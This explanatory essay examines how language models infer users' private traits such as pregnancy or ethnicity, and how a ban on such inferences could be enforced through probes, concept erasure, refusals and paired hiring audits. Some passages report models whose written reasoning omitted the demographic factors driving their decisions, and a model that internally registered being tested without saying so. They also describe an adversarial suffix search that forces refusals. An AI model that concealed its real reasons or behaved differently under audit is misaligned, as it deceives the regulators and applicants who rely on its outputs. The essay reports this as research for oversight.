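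The law keeps courts from using much of the remaining evidence about jurors. A criminal jury normally gives no reasons for its verdict. Under Rule 606(b), a court reviewing a verdict generally may not hear a juror describe what the jury discussed or how anyone reached a decision. If a juror said afterwards that they had convicted the bookkeeper because she did not testify, the verdict would usually stand. The rule has exceptions for outside information and outside pressure, and in 2017 the Supreme Court added one for clear statements that a juror relied on racial stereotypes to convict. Secrecy lets jurors speak freely and keeps losing parties from harassing them. Companies that use models have a weaker claim to secrecy, although their customers may have good privacy reasons to object to complete logs.

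Courts presume that jurors follow instructions partly because courts have few ways to check. A regulator has less excuse for presuming that a model follows instructions, and more reason to check, because a jury decides one case while a model may repeat the same mistake for millions of customers. The regulator also cannot assume that what works on jurors will work on a model. A good reason may persuade jurors because they care about a fair verdict and must answer to each other, and experiments on people do not show whether a model would respond the same way.

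## What general-purpose models infer without being asked

A language model infers things about the person writing to it without being asked, because its training rewards it for doing so. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and information about the writer improves those predictions. In French, for example, a man born in Lyon writes "je suis né à Lyon", while a woman writes "née". A model processing a memoir will predict that ending better if it has picked up clues to the author's sex from earlier pages.

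Let $g$ stand for a trait of the writer. The best possible prediction of the next word is

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_g P(\text{word} \mid \text{text}, g)\,P(g \mid \text{text})$$

If the memoir so far makes it 80% likely that the author is a woman, and either "né" or "née" must come next, the best prediction gives "née" a probability of 0.8. The last term in the formula is the inference about the writer. It affects the prediction without being stated, just as the probability that a customer belongs to a certain group affects the price in an insurer's pricing model. The formula does not prove that a model stores the trait, since many separate associations between words could produce the same predictions.

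Companies then train the model further to act as an assistant, and information about the user often helps it do this too. For example, a good answer about school-leaving exams depends on which country the user lives in. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a language model makes about its user.

### Four kinds of inference

Suppose a woman asks an assistant which cheeses to avoid and how much folic acid to take, but never says she is pregnant. A model could infer her pregnancy in four ways.

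| Kind of inference | Example | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Made on request | Someone pastes her messages into a model and asks whether she is pregnant | The person who asked, and anyone who can read the logs |
| Stated unprompted | The assistant congratulates her | The woman herself |
| Stored in memory | The assistant saves a note that she is pregnant and uses it in later conversations | Anyone who can open the memory |
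| Latent | The assistant plans her a holiday with short walks and no wine tasting, and does not say why | Possibly nobody |

The first three kinds of inference leave words that an investigator can read. A latent inference leaves only its effect on the output, as when a pricing model charges Muslim customers more without labelling anyone as Muslim. To detect it, an investigator would have to compare her holiday plan with the one she would have got without the earlier questions, or examine the model's internal activity.

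An assistant can also infer things that its stored memories don't contain. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) separates memory, which holds what a user has told the system, from inference, which goes beyond it. For example, "she asked about folic acid" is a memory and "she is pregnant" is an inference. An assistant that keeps the memory can infer the pregnancy again whenever it is relevant, so deleting a note about the pregnancy might achieve very little.

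Researchers have paid less attention to these inferences than to models repeating their training data. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting conversations from direct leaks. The remaining 8% covered three problems, one of which was inferring people's attributes.

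### Traits guessed on request

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurement in *Beyond Memorization*. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including age, sex, location and income. To illustrate the task, they invented a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

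GPT-4 did best, guessing 85.5% of 1,066 labels correctly on its first try. It got sex right 97.8% of the time and income 62.5%. After commercial software removed place names and other identifying details, it still got location right about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

The researchers labelled the Reddit users' traits by reading their comments, without knowing the real traits. They used search engines and the names of the forums to help, and left out labels they were unsure of. They also sampled from forums where people were likely to discuss personal matters. The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about people whose comments revealed their traits. It is weak evidence about the average person, and the models are now several generations old.

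*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) had better labels, because users reported their own age, gender and country. In February 2026, the researchers collected the complete ChatGPT histories of volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, mostly about work, habits or state of mind. Users hardly ever stated their gender outright.

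The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to remove messages that stated the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then gave the same model the remaining messages of 1,057 users and asked it to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country. The scores below, which run from 0 to 1, combine how many members of each group the model found with how often it was right when it named that group.

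| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | A simpler statistical model | Always giving the commonest answer | Where Llama did worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | Found 53% of Pakistani users |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | Found 50% of women |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | Found none of the 59 users aged 45 or over |

These results mean that the model identified gender correctly for roughly 76% of users, a modest improvement over the 66% it would have got right by always answering "male". For most users whose gender or country it identified, the first 5% of their history was enough.

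The country result probably overstates how much the model can infer from subtle clues. The filter's categories did not include location, and the study's description of its methods suggests that the software for spotting place names only helped count disclosures. Some messages may therefore have named a city. Many Brazilians also wrote in Portuguese, which is a strong clue when nobody else in the sample comes from a Portuguese-speaking country.

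Zaman and Garimella also examined 600 of the model's explanations for its answers. Four stereotypes recurred: the model associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. It could therefore mistake a woman in Lahore who asked for help with Linux for a man in the United States.

For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers could compare ChatGPT histories with Google searches and YouTube activity. ChatGPT histories gave the best scores for education (0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52). YouTube searches gave the best score for religion (0.83), compared with 0.71 for ChatGPT. If 80% of the sample was Hindu, as in India overall, always answering "Hindu" would also have scored about 0.71. The ChatGPT score may therefore contain almost no information about an individual's religion.

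### What an assistant's emails give away

People increasingly let assistants write to others on their behalf, using what the assistant remembers about them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such messages reveal private facts that the recipient does not need. For example, an assistant that remembers its user has diabetes books a hotel for a work trip. Its email asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The colleague arranging the trip can easily guess that the user has diabetes, even though the email never mentions it.

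The researchers invented ten people and gave each a memory of 27 ordinary statements. They then added three records that pointed to one of ten sensitive attributes, such as pregnancy, gout, Judaism, Islam or financial distress. The assistant had to answer one of ten routine messages about topics such as flights, meals or lodging. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes.

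The researchers repeated the test without the three sensitive records and subtracted the result to correct for lucky guesses. They also left out cases where the assistant needed the sensitive information for the task. They tested five models, first with an ordinary instruction to personalise the reply and then with an added instruction not to overshare.

| Model | Named the attribute, ordinary instruction | Recipient could guess it, ordinary instruction | Named the attribute, privacy instruction | Recipient could guess it, privacy instruction |
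|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The privacy instruction nearly eliminated explicit disclosure in three of the models, so a regulator who searched outgoing emails for the word "diabetes" would have found almost nothing. But these models' replies still revealed the attribute in 16% to 25% of cases. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer did not help much.

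These percentages are higher than the risk from a single email because the researchers generated five replies in each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. They also told the guessing model to look for private attributes, and few hotel clerks would look for them. But an assistant may send hundreds of emails a year, and a company could easily run software like the guessing model on all the mail it receives.

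In most of these tests the assistant did not have to infer the condition, because 24 of the 30 sensitive records named it. Huang and colleagues therefore tried GPT-6.1 Sol on records without the name, such as a tax document that listed insulin and glucose monitors but not the diagnosis. With the privacy instruction, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when most records named the condition. This does not establish that the assistant inferred diabetes, since it could have exposed the user's condition just as well by passing on a detail about insulin without drawing any conclusion.

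### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it turns it into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers can look for a latent inference there with a probe. They collect activations from many conversations with users whose sex, say, they already know. They then fit a simple classifier to those activations and test it on conversations it has not seen. A typical probe multiplies each number in the activations $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

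$$P(\text{female} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The probe is deliberately simple so that it has to detect the trait in the activations and can do little complex computation itself.

In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, to read its estimates of the user's age, gender, level of education and socioeconomic status. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers then built a dashboard that let users see and change the model's estimates.

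These figures may be weaker evidence than they look that the model forms a detailed picture of its user, because Chen and colleagues used conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with assigned traits. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how easily those traits could be predicted from the text alone, using a classifier that counted words and short sequences of letters and did not use any language model's activations.

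| Trait | Probe on the model's activations | Counting words and letters |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

Garg suggests measuring how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe captures:

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{text alone}}{\text{maximum} - \text{text alone}}$$

For gender, taking the maximum as 100%, the probes achieved $(0.94 - 0.92)/(1 - 0.92)$, or about a quarter, of the possible improvement over the word counts. For education, the ratio is below zero. The word counts leave so little room for improvement in these data that small errors change the ratio a lot, so the safer conclusion is that the probes did no better than the word counts. The model might still represent its users' traits, but we can't tell from these conversations because the actors made those traits evident in the text.

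Later researchers tested probes on real conversations and found them much worse at identifying users' actual traits. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma, Google's open-weight model, generally scored below 0.3 out of 1 on a dataset of real users, though they beat simple baselines for most traits.

Another approach looks for how a model would answer questions about the user, whether or not the answers are true. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked three open-weight models multiple-choice questions about the users in thousands of real chats and adversarial prompts, then trained probes to predict each model's answers from its activations. Probes trained on artificial messages that stated a user's trait scored 0.98 or more on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes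 trained on the natural conversations scored about 0.7.

Researchers can read a model's estimate of its user fairly well, although the estimate itself may be inaccurate. If a hiring model treats an applicant as a man because the applicant writes about Linux, the applicant is being treated according to an inferred gender, whether or not the inference is correct. A regulator who tests probes only against people's real traits could miss this.

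A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the trait. A supermarket's records of halal meat purchases would let an analyst identify many Muslim customers, even if the supermarket had never tried to identify them. A model's activations likewise preserve much information about the text, and a probe may find a trait in them even if that trait has no effect on the model's answer.

To test for an effect, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Holmov and colleagues learned a compressed version of the model's estimate of the user, edited it and put it back. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing the estimate towards another value, such as from male to female, changed 78% of the model's answers about that trait, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. Edits also changed a film recommendation and the main character in a story. Altering the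 model's estimate of the user's intentions changed whether the model refused the same harmful request.

This is much better evidence that the model uses the estimate than a probe's accuracy is. But the edits were imprecise, and on average they also changed 37% of answers about traits the researchers had not targeted. The experiment also shows what happens when someone forces the estimate to change, not how often the estimate affects ordinary answers. An investigator would still need to test the decisions a company makes with the model.

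### Whether everything reveals everything

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* disputes the claim that AI can infer any trait from any data. If that were true, it would be pointless for the law to treat some kinds of data as sensitive, and the paper uses "privacy nihilism" to mean the view that we should therefore abandon such categories. Its main objection is to "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complicated concept to fit whatever data they have.

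In one of the essay's examples, a developer collects the social media profiles of people who have stated a party, trains a model to tell the two groups apart, and announces that the model can detect political orientation. But the developer never had to explain what political orientation is or why someone's number of friends should be evidence of it. The essay contrasts this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which learned from data that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed since 1971.

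Much of the evidence above supports the sceptics. Chen and colleagues used role-played users, whose convenient labels clearly made the result look stronger than it was. Income and voting preference were hard to infer from any of the Indian users' histories, and age was hard to infer in the four-country sample. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested what models could infer from the adverts a person sees. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate than people on education (51% against 34%) and employment (53% against 38%), but it was still wrong about half the time. Income was difficult for both.

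The objection is weaker against language models than against the systems it describes. A model trained on Facebook Likes relies on correlations that may have no explanation. GPT-4 placed the writer of the invented comment in Melbourne because Melbourne drivers make hook turns, and a person can check that reasoning. The same applies to a recipient who infers diabetes from a request to store insulin. These inferences rest on relevant facts, and a model that knows more of those facts will probably draw more inferences like these. Llama 3.3 is well behind the best current models, so its scores are not an upper limit on what someone could infer from the same chat logs today.

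The measurements therefore support a narrower claim than "everything from everything". Models can infer some traits from ordinary text but can hardly infer others, and this varies by person. That is enough to make a rule that protects only explicit statements inadequate. Legal categories are still useful, because a company can learn more from a medical record than from a request for a recipe. Under the essay's proposal, the type of data would remain one consideration, along with who receives the information and for what purpose.

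### Which inferences users accept

Those other considerations also matter to users. Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to upload their chat histories to a tool that displayed inferences about them. Each participant chose six to rate, and the tool added six that it had scored as especially sensitive. This produced 215 ratings instead of 216, because the tool found too few inferences for one participant.

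Most participants were more curious than upset. They rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and judged 77% of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, in the study's "creepy corner", the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One participant said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she saw that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated.

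Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they thought were wrong, but also with 15 that they thought were right. The accurate ones included details of unpublished research and a legal record that touched on gender identity. Participants generally wanted to correct the wrong inferences, but they wanted to limit who could use some of the accurate ones.

Participants' comfort depended heavily on who received the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside services used it to take actions for the user. One participant said that choosing to use the assistant meant accepting the company's inferences in return for its help, but that this exchange did not include advertisers.

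These preferences fit a ban on sharing or using an inference better than a ban on drawing it. However, the sample was only 18 people, 15 of whom used language models every day. People who refuse to discuss their health with a chatbot, or who would not upload their history to a research tool, might well object to the company drawing the inference at all.

The participants were also able to object only because the tool showed them the inferences. ChatGPT users can read and delete its saved memories, but they have no similar list of the conclusions it draws anew in each conversation.

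## Applying an inference ban to a general-purpose model

Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose language model to screen applications for an accounting job, in a country that forbids anyone to infer a job applicant's ethnicity. The ban covers latent inferences as well as stated ones. The employer gives the model the job description and each application, and asks whether to interview the applicant. One applicant studied at Howard University, a historically Black university, speaks Yoruba and keeps the accounts of a Nigerian community association. All three facts could help her get the job on merit, but together they leave little doubt about her ethnicity.

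The employer never asks about ethnicity, and the model answers only yes or no. A regulator could try to enforce the ban on the model's input text, its output text, its internal activations or the resulting decisions.

### Removing clues from applications

Removing applicants' names from résumés does not stop a model from inferring race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymised résumés describing the candidate as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. Some copies named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black. Others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white, have broadly similar standing and are in the same two cities. Several open-weight models recommended more interviews for the candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse. The colleges may differ in ways other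 than race, but editing the models' activations to target only race and gender removed most of the gap.

The employer could also delete colleges, then languages and voluntary work. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that chooses more carefully what to change. One model guesses a trait from a text and explains its reasoning step by step. The software also measures which words a small model weights most heavily when making the same guess. Another model then rewrites the revealing parts, and the process repeats. When GPT-4o did the guessing, rewriting cut its accuracy across eight traits from 71% to about 27%.

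The benefit varied a lot by trait. These results are for Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model.

| Trait | Guessed correctly from the original text | Guessed correctly after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

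Yan and colleagues did not test ethnicity. The closest trait they tested is probably place of birth, and that result is encouraging. But they used artificial online comments, where a writer can leave out a detail about her home town and still make her point. To hide the accountant's ethnicity, the software would have to obscure her degree, one of her languages and some of her relevant experience.

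This kind of rewriting also breaks the ban it is meant to enforce, because the software has to infer each applicant's ethnicity to identify the words that reveal it. A legislature that wanted employers to use such software would need an exception for it, like the one auditors need to estimate race. The exception could require the software to discard its inferences and pass on only the rewritten application.

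A regulator could require employers to remove names, photographs and addresses from applications, and to measure how well a strong model can still guess ethnicity from what remains. Employers could run this test on applicants who have volunteered their ethnicity. They would have to repeat it whenever they changed models, because a more capable model could combine clues that the earlier one missed.

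### Refusals, instructions and written reasoning

Developers can train a model to refuse to make certain inferences. The GPT-4o System Card, OpenAI's 2024 report on the risks and safeguards of a model that could hold spoken conversations, describes an example. OpenAI trained the model to refuse "ungrounded inference", such as guessing a speaker's race, religion or intelligence from their voice. Because a voice can plausibly reveal accent and nationality, OpenAI trained the model to answer questions about these cautiously, for instance by saying that someone seems to have a British accent. An early version handled 60% of such requests correctly, and the released version handled 84%.

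OpenAI's distinction depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which makes it a poor fit for an inference ban. The accountant's application strongly supports a conclusion about her ethnicity, so a model that refused only ungrounded inferences would not refuse this one.

Yan and colleagues report that models with safety training do not refuse requests to infer traits from written text. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests about voices, answered the questions and got 71% of traits right. Newer models may refuse more often.

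Yan and colleagues also found a way for writers to provoke refusals. Their software appends a short string to a text and changes it at random until a model, when asked about the writer, starts its reply with words like "I cannot". With the string attached, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 54% to under 2%. The search requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, so the researchers applied it only to open models. One of these, Qwen 2.5, tended to name the trait even after beginning to refuse, so they searched for strings that made it name the wrong trait instead. A job applicant would gain little from either method, since she may lose the interview if a screening model replies "I cannot".

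Providers also restrict their customers by contract. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban classifying people by personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes, and ban automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. OpenAI could enforce these terms against an employer that asked the model for each applicant's ethnicity. If the employer only asked whom to interview and had a manager review the answers, its prompts would show no violation of either rule.

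The employer might instead instruct the model to ignore ethnicity, as a judge instructs a jury. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, ranging from a brief reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. They gave models pairs of real résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, which signalled race and gender. In this simple setting, the instructions kept interview rates nearly equal between groups.

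The instructions stopped working when the researchers added realistic details about a company: its name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and white candidates in the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers also told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

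Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but it was about as large after they deleted those phrases. A ban on inferring ethnicity would also cover this behaviour, and a rejected white applicant could complain.

Karvonen and Marks searched for keywords in the models' written reasoning and had GPT-4o review it, but neither method found any mention of race or gender in any model's reasoning. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had extra training in reasoning, in a test where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when only the demographic signal changed, yet its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. They suggest that models may report their reasoning more faithfully on problems they can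 only solve by writing out the steps. A model can reject a résumé without writing anything down, and can easily produce an acceptable reason afterwards.

A regulator could demand refusal rates for spoken and written requests, and inspect the employer's prompts and the model's answers. These checks would expose an employer that asked about ethnicity or a model that volunteered it. They would not detect an inference in the accountant's case, because her file would contain only a "no" and perhaps a paragraph about her experience. Penalising a model for mentioning ethnicity could make matters worse, because the model might learn to stop mentioning it while still inferring it.

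### Erasing ethnicity from the activations

A developer can also edit the model's activations so that they no longer carry the trait, which researchers call concept erasure. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what this requires if the aim is to defeat linear probes, the simple classifiers that add up weighted activations. Let $h_i$ be one number in the activations, and let $z$ be 1 for applicants in a certain ethnic group and 0 for everyone else. The condition is

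$$\operatorname{Cov}(h_i, z) = E[h_i z] - E[h_i]\,E[z] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Here it is zero exactly when $h_i$ has the same average in the ethnic group as among all other applicants. Belrose and colleagues proved that if this holds for every $h_i$, a linear probe trained with any of the usual measures of error can do no better than give the same estimate for everybody. The converse is also true, so a linear probe can do better if any of the averages differ.

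LEACE satisfies this condition while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with ethnicity, and then reverses the rescaling.

Two groups can have the same average activations and still be distinguishable. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for half the applicants in the ethnic group, −1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone else. Its average is 0 both inside and outside the group, so LEACE would not change it, and a linear probe could not use it to predict who belongs to the group. But a program that squared the number could identify everyone's group without error. A language model's later layers are also non-linear, so they could do something similar. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block all non-linear recovery of a trait without damaging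 other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

The researchers tried LEACE on a task close to hiring. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn short professional biographies into activations, and trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified the women and the men in it.

| | Correct professions | Typical gap between women and men |
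|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 19.8 points |
| After erasing gender | 77.3% | 8.4 points |
| After erasing gender and retraining the classifier | 78.1% | 15.8 points |

The last row should concern regulators because most of the gap returned once the classifier adapted to the edited activations, even though a linear probe could no longer detect gender.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a gap like this can survive. Suppose 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B are qualified according to the employer's past decisions. A score inside the model averages 10 for qualified applicants and 0 for the rest, whatever their group. The score then averages 6 for group A and 4 for group B, so it carries some information about ethnicity.

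Erasure must make the two groups' average scores equal. Subtracting 1 from every score in group A and adding 1 to every score in group B would bring both averages to 5. But qualified applicants would then average 9 in group A and 11 in group B. Among qualified applicants, the score could now help tell the groups apart, which was impossible before the edit.

The problem is general. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the shares of each group who are qualified, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the average scores of qualified and unqualified applicants. If the score gives nothing away among the qualified or among the unqualified, the groups' overall averages are equal only when

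$$(\pi_A - \pi_B)(m_1 - m_0) = 0$$

If ethnic groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified, either the score leaks ethnicity somewhere or its average is the same for qualified and unqualified applicants. In the second case, a linear classifier can't use the score to tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

He and colleagues tested this on images, using 85 pairs of facial attributes and four vision models. After LEACE, attributes remained detectable within the task groups in all four models. They also developed a version that equalises the averages separately within each task group. On chest X-rays, this version recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE and leaked about as much as LEACE within each diagnosis. In hiring, it would leave in place whatever knowing that an applicant is qualified reveals about her ethnicity. Legislators would therefore have to decide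 whether a ban covers that information too. If it did, an employer could hardly comply, because any accurate judgement of who is qualified would reveal the same information.

Karvonen and Marks aimed only to keep race and gender from affecting decisions. They averaged a model's activations over artificial examples that signalled one group and then the other, and took the difference as the direction for that trait. Let $h$ be the activations, $u$ that direction with its length set to 1, and $b$ the midpoint between the two groups along it. At every word and in every layer, the edit replaces $h$ with

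$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The edit moves every applicant to the same neutral point along that direction and leaves everything else unchanged. In realistic tests on four open-weight models, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on the college résumés, although the researchers had not used colleges to build it. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

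These are the best results of any defence against biased screening described here, but they don't establish that the models stopped inferring race. The researchers measured the models' decisions and didn't test whether a probe could still find race in the edited activations. The edit would therefore help an employer comply with a ban on using race, but it is weaker evidence of compliance with a ban on inferring it.

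Only someone with access to a model's activations can make such an edit, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot do it without the provider's help. A regulator could require providers to offer a screening mode with ethnicity edited out, and to report how well linear and non-linear probes still detect ethnicity, both overall and among qualified applicants. The provider would need examples labelled by ethnicity to build and test the edit. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The tests would miss any group for which the provider had no labels, and any trace of ethnicity that its probes were too simple to find.

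### Reading the activations as text

An inspector might prefer a tool that describes what a model represents without being told what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built at Anthropic. One language model turns a set of activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, giving higher rewards to descriptions that preserve more information. The descriptions include traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the context implies but may not state.

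With such a tool, an inspector could get a description of the model's activations just after it has read the accountant's application. If the description mentioned her ethnicity, that would be a good reason to investigate but not proof, because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. The absence of her ethnicity from the description would prove even less.

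In the Anthropic interpretability team's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. The British government's AI Security Institute considers monitoring AI systems a hard technical problem, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

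Regulators may still come to depend on tools that read a model's activations, because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. For now, a regulator could reasonably use activation readings to decide which systems to examine, but not to convict or clear anyone.

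### Changing only the ethnic signal

A regulator can also ignore how the model works and test whether ethnicity changes its decisions. One way is to compare interview rates for real or invented applicants from two groups. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent applications needed from each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

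The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For rates of 51.5% and 48.5%, a gap of 3 percentage points, $n$ is about 4,400. Few employers receive that many applications from each group for one kind of job. A provider whose customers screen millions of applicants could easily do the comparison if it knew the applicants' ethnicity.

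Matched pairs usually need far fewer applications. The auditor submits each application twice, changing only the ethnic signal, so differences in experience or grades between applicants no longer obscure the result. Only pairs in which the model gives two different answers are informative. If $d$ is the share of such pairs, the number of pairs needed is roughly

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,d}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

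Suppose the model selects only the first version in 4% of pairs and only the second in 1%, again a gap of 3 points. Then $d$ is 5% and about 440 pairs are enough. If the model gives different answers in 10% of pairs, the auditor needs about 870. If the two answers in a pair are unrelated, matching doesn't help. At a selection rate of 50%, half the pairs would then differ, and the auditor would need about 4,400. This can happen if the model's answers are very random, so it helps to run some unchanged applications twice to see how often the answer changes by itself.

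The auditor also needs hundreds of different applications. Submitting one application 440 times would measure very precisely how the model treats one person.

A paired test can even provide evidence about an individual. The accountant's lawyer could submit her application repeatedly, with and without the clues to her ethnicity, and see whether her chances changed.

It is less obvious which details the lawyer should change. Her name is easy to replace, but the other clues to her ethnicity are also qualifications. If she replaces Yoruba with Portuguese and the answer changes, the employer can say that the language matters because it has clients in Lagos. If she changes only her name, the model may still infer her ethnicity from the other clues, and both versions could get the same answer even though ethnicity affected both. Auditors would do better to vary several clues, separately and in combination,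 using replacements that independent recruiters consider equally valuable.

Karvonen and Marks also show that an unrealistic test can easily clear a biased system. The models they tested passed with bare résumés but failed once the prompt described a real company. An auditor should therefore use the employer's actual prompt and settings, and test again when the provider updates the model. Matched applications should also look genuine, because a screening model that recognised an audit could behave better during it than with real applicants. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested without saying so.

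A regulator could require employers to run paired tests before using a screening system and at regular intervals afterwards, and to keep the applications and results. The tests would catch many violations that leave no trace in the model's text, including unintended ones. They would not catch an inference that doesn't change a decision. If the model infers the accountant's ethnicity but still recommends her, as it would have without the clues, it will pass the test despite breaking a ban on making that inference.

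### Provider or deployer

The law also has to decide whether the provider, which supplies the model, or the deployer, in this case the employer, is responsible for a violation. The AI Act's ban on inferring race would not apply to the accountant's application, because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions explain how the Commission would divide responsibility for general-purpose systems, and the same division could work for a broader ban.

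Under the guidelines, a provider should not supply a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or to be used directly for a prohibited purpose. The provider should also build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and exclude prohibited practices in its terms of use. A deployer must not use a system for a prohibited practice or bypass the provider's safeguards.

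This division of responsibility works well when someone asks for the forbidden conclusion. If the employer tells the model to label each applicant's ethnicity, the employer is responsible. If the model complies readily because the provider never trained it to refuse, the provider may be responsible too. It works badly for the yes-or-no screener, because the provider could point to its refusal training and usage policy, and the employer could show that it told the model to ignore ethnicity. Both might have fully followed the guidelines, and the accountant could still lose the interview because of an inference neither requested.

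The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems would put more of the burden on the employer. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that builds its own screener from a chatbot might therefore have to examine it for bias and document how it works. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The duties make sense for choices the employer controls, such as the prompt, but an employer that rents a closed model cannot examine or edit its activations.

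*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a more detailed way of assigning responsibility. It would specify which data an AI system may access, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what actions it may take. The system would keep a record tracing the source data through each inference, recommendation and decision to its effect, including every handoff between AI agents. An investigator could then see whether a forbidden inference came from the employer's instructions, the provider's model or another company's tool.

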